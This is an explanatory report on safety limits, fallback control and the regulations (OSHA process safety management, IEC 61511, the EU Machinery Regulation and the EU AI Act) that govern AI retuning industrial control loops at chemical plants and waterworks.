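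The four limits don't need to be equally cautious. Refusing a command causes almost no disruption, and a handover to a good conventional controller causes little, so a plant can set both limits cautiously. It should set the trip further from normal operation, though never later than the formula allows. If the milder limits stop most faults, the trip will rarely activate.

Requiring a reading to stay above the limit for a few seconds prevents many false trips from electrical noise. For the tank at normal inflow, a five-second delay lets the level rise by less than a centimetre, which is acceptable. The same delay could be too long for a vessel whose pressure doubles in ten seconds.

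After a handover, the AI should not regain control as soon as the level drops below 2.5 metres, because a faulty AI could push it straight back up and control would alternate between the AI and the fallback. The plant can instead return control only after the level has stayed below 2.2 metres for half an hour and a person has confirmed the return.

Frequent interventions may mean that the limit is in the wrong place. In Rosenthal's main test of the validator, 534 of 590 rejections occurred because the required purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the validator rejected the required purity and then substituted the same value, which changed nothing. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the validator rejected the required purity and had no earlier target to fall back on. But the validator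 also replaced 318 proposals that missed the required purity, so switching it off would have removed real protection. The better fix is to make the gap between the target and the limit wider than the normal overshoot, and to give the plant an approved fallback before the AI issues its first command.

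## What standards and law require

No law requires every plant to have most of the safeguards described so far. Most of the rules that bind plants predate AI-written control logic, and the EU's main rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| US process safety rule (OSHA 1910.119) | Employers with large quantities of hazardous chemicals | 1992 |
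| IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 | Nobody automatically, but regulators and contracts often rely on them | Current editions date from 2016 and 2010 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers of machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers and users of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Providers and users of high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 |

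One case shows where these rules are clear and where they need interpretation. A controller holds the temperature of a chemical reactor by moving a cooling valve. Once an hour, an AI sets the loop's gain within an engineer-approved range of 2% to 6% of valve opening per degree. It can't change the setpoint, the alarm limits or the interlocks. The AI makes 8,760 of these adjustments a year, each small and permitted.

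The range is safe only under the conditions in which the engineers checked it. If halving production doubles the effect of each valve movement on the temperature, a gain of 6% has the effect that 12% had before, and the temperature may start to swing.

### The US rule on managing change

In the United States, the main rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, issued by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. It covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It doesn't cover a water tank. It also exempts flammable liquids that are stored in unpressurised tanks and stay below their boiling point without cooling, so it would probably not have covered the petrol tank at Buncefield.

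Before changing a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- who has to authorise it

The employer also has to inform and train the affected staff before start-up, and update safety records such as the limits for temperature and pressure. The employer decides how deep the assessment goes, and the rule doesn't require a simulation, a second reviewer or a trial period. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program contains almost identical wording, which J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces. ISHN notes that major-hazard sites in Britain must have written change procedures too.

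OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a burnt-out PLC for the same model with the same program would qualify. A new version of the AI is harder to classify, because it might satisfy a specification that requires only a gain between 2% and 6%, yet choose very different values from the old version. OSHA (2006) told an employer in a letter that this part of the rule doesn't require a file proving that a replacement was in kind. A plant that wrongly treated a new AI version as a replacement in kind might therefore have no record of the decision.

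OSHA's non-mandatory guidance on the rule comes closest to addressing the hourly case. OSHA lists computer program revisions, changes to alarms and interlocks, and temporary changes among the changes that employers have to manage. But it writes that the operator needs flexibility "within the established parameters", and that operation outside them requires review and approval.

Installing the AI on the reactor is clearly a change, so the plant has to assess it first. Each hourly adjustment may also count as a change, depending on how the requirement is read. On a strict reading, a new gain is a program revision, so the plant needs 8,760 assessments a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,190 hours, more than one person's working year. On a looser reading, the adjustments are normal operation within approved limits.

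The looser reading seems more sensible, because thousands of near-identical approvals would soon become a formality. But it is uncertain, because OSHA's examples of parameters are pressures, temperatures and flow rates, not gains, and the guidance on managing change doesn't mention AI. A plant that relies on this reading should assess the whole range before it installs the AI, and record the conditions in which the range is valid. OSHA lists new production rates as a source of changes that need managing, so halving production should trigger a review that includes the AI's range.

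If a bad gain nearly caused a catastrophic release, the employer would have to start an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The rule doesn't require the employer to publish it, which is one reason near misses involving AI could stay out of public view.

### Standards for safety systems

The IEC 61511 standard is not a law, but it has some legal weight in the United States. OSHA requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In a 2000 letter, OSHA said it considered the US standard that preceded IEC 61511 to be one of these practices.

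IEC 61511 requires plants to have a formal procedure for modifying a safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an engineering textbook, quotes the 2004 US edition, which requires plants to document, review and approve every change except a like-for-like replacement. Plants must also analyse how a modification would affect safety before making it. An AI that adjusted a reactor's trip setting every hour without this process would breach the standard, however small the adjustments.

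The standard also requires the basic control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets IEC 61511. The AI may therefore retune the temperature loop but must not be able to reach the trip through that loop.

The loop's gain belongs to basic control, so the procedure for modifying safety systems doesn't cover it. The AI can still make the safety system act more often. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual rate of demands on a safety function with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. If the temperature starts to swing and trips the reactor four times a year instead of once in ten years, the plant has to respond. But the standard gives no method for checking a loop whose gain changes every hour, so the plant has to decide how much to test in advance.

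IEC 61508 is the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds. It covers electronic safety systems in any industry and grades safety functions by how reliable they have to be, from level 1 to level 4. Its 2010 edition barely mentions AI. A table of software techniques lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A designer may still use the technique but has to justify it. The entry doesn't apply to the hourly AI, which has no part in a safety function.

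ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI separate enough to have no effect. The hourly AI would probably count as having an indirect effect, since poor tuning can cause more trips.

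IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, and ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, from the 2024 report. Both were still drafts in 2025, so anyone designing a safety function with AI should check for final versions before relying on the older texts.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the date in its text as corrected in 2023, and replaces an older directive. It mainly binds manufacturers, who have to show that a machine is safe before they sell it. A chemical plant contains many machines, such as pumps and conveyors, but the complete plant usually isn't a single machine.

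The regulation has a special category for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One example would be a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near and keeps learning to recognise people. An independent body has to assess such a component, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone. It is less clear whether the category includes a trained model whose parameters don't change after sale.

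Manufacturers must also set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This is the clearest prohibition in these texts for AI that modifies a safety function.

Suppose the AI makes its hourly adjustments to a conveyor's speed loop instead of the reactor, and a separate device stops the conveyor in an emergency. The AI isn't performing a safety function, so its ability to learn doesn't by itself require an outside assessment. If the manufacturer planned the retuning and covered the whole range of gains in the risk assessment, the adjustments aren't a "substantial modification" of the machine. A factory that adds the AI later may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the AI creates a new hazard that calls for extra protective devices.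 Whether a given range of gains creates such a hazard is a matter of engineering judgement.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months before then, manufacturers will have to follow only the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour.

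### When the AI Act applies to a control loop

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems. An AI in a plant can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production isn't one of these sectors, so the reactor's AI could be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product.

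At a waterworks, the hourly AI might retune the loop that controls pressure in the drinking-water mains. Two paragraphs added by the Omnibus help determine whether it is a safety component. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component. However, an AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one, even if it would otherwise fall under that exclusion. The waterworks AI is therefore not a safety component if poor tuning could only waste electricity, but it may be one if poor tuning could burst a main or let contaminated water in.

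The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity but aren't needed for it to function. A water network, however, needs its pressure control to function.

None of the examples the European Commission has published from its draft guidelines involves retuning a control loop, and the closest ones differ on whether the AI is high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network and an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. An AI that forecasts electricity demand isn't high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions, and neither is one that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently. By the same reasoning,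 a waterworks with independent pressure relief would have a better case that its AI isn't high-risk than a waterworks without it.

Under the draft, the infrastructure rules also apply only if a government has designated the AI's user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same AI could therefore be high-risk in one town's waterworks but not in another's.

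The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May 2026, before the EU adopted the Omnibus with its new definition of a safety component. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### What human oversight means

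Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed the AI, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The organisation using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

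None of this requires a person to approve each action, so the waterworks' AI could keep retuning the loop every hour. The Act requires oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room for interpretation about how closely someone has to watch it. A stop button would help meet the requirement, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a fault that nobody had noticed.

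The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which the user must retain for at least six months. CISA and its partners warn in their voluntary guidance that regulators may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions, and that producing one may be difficult. It is easy to record the 4,380 gains from six months of operation, but much harder to record why the AI chose each one.

Under the Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. Hourly retuning within a documented range would qualify. But providers of AI for water, gas, heating and electricity supply carry out that assessment themselves, so an outside body may never check the range.

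### The postponed dates

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

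A waterworks that starts using its AI before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless the AI's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers identical units that the provider sells later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The hourly adjustments probably don't count as a change of design, because making them is the AI's purpose. Retraining the AI or replacing its language model might count, but the Omnibus sets no threshold for a significant change. A private water company could therefore have a legal reason to keep an old AI instead of installing a safer version.
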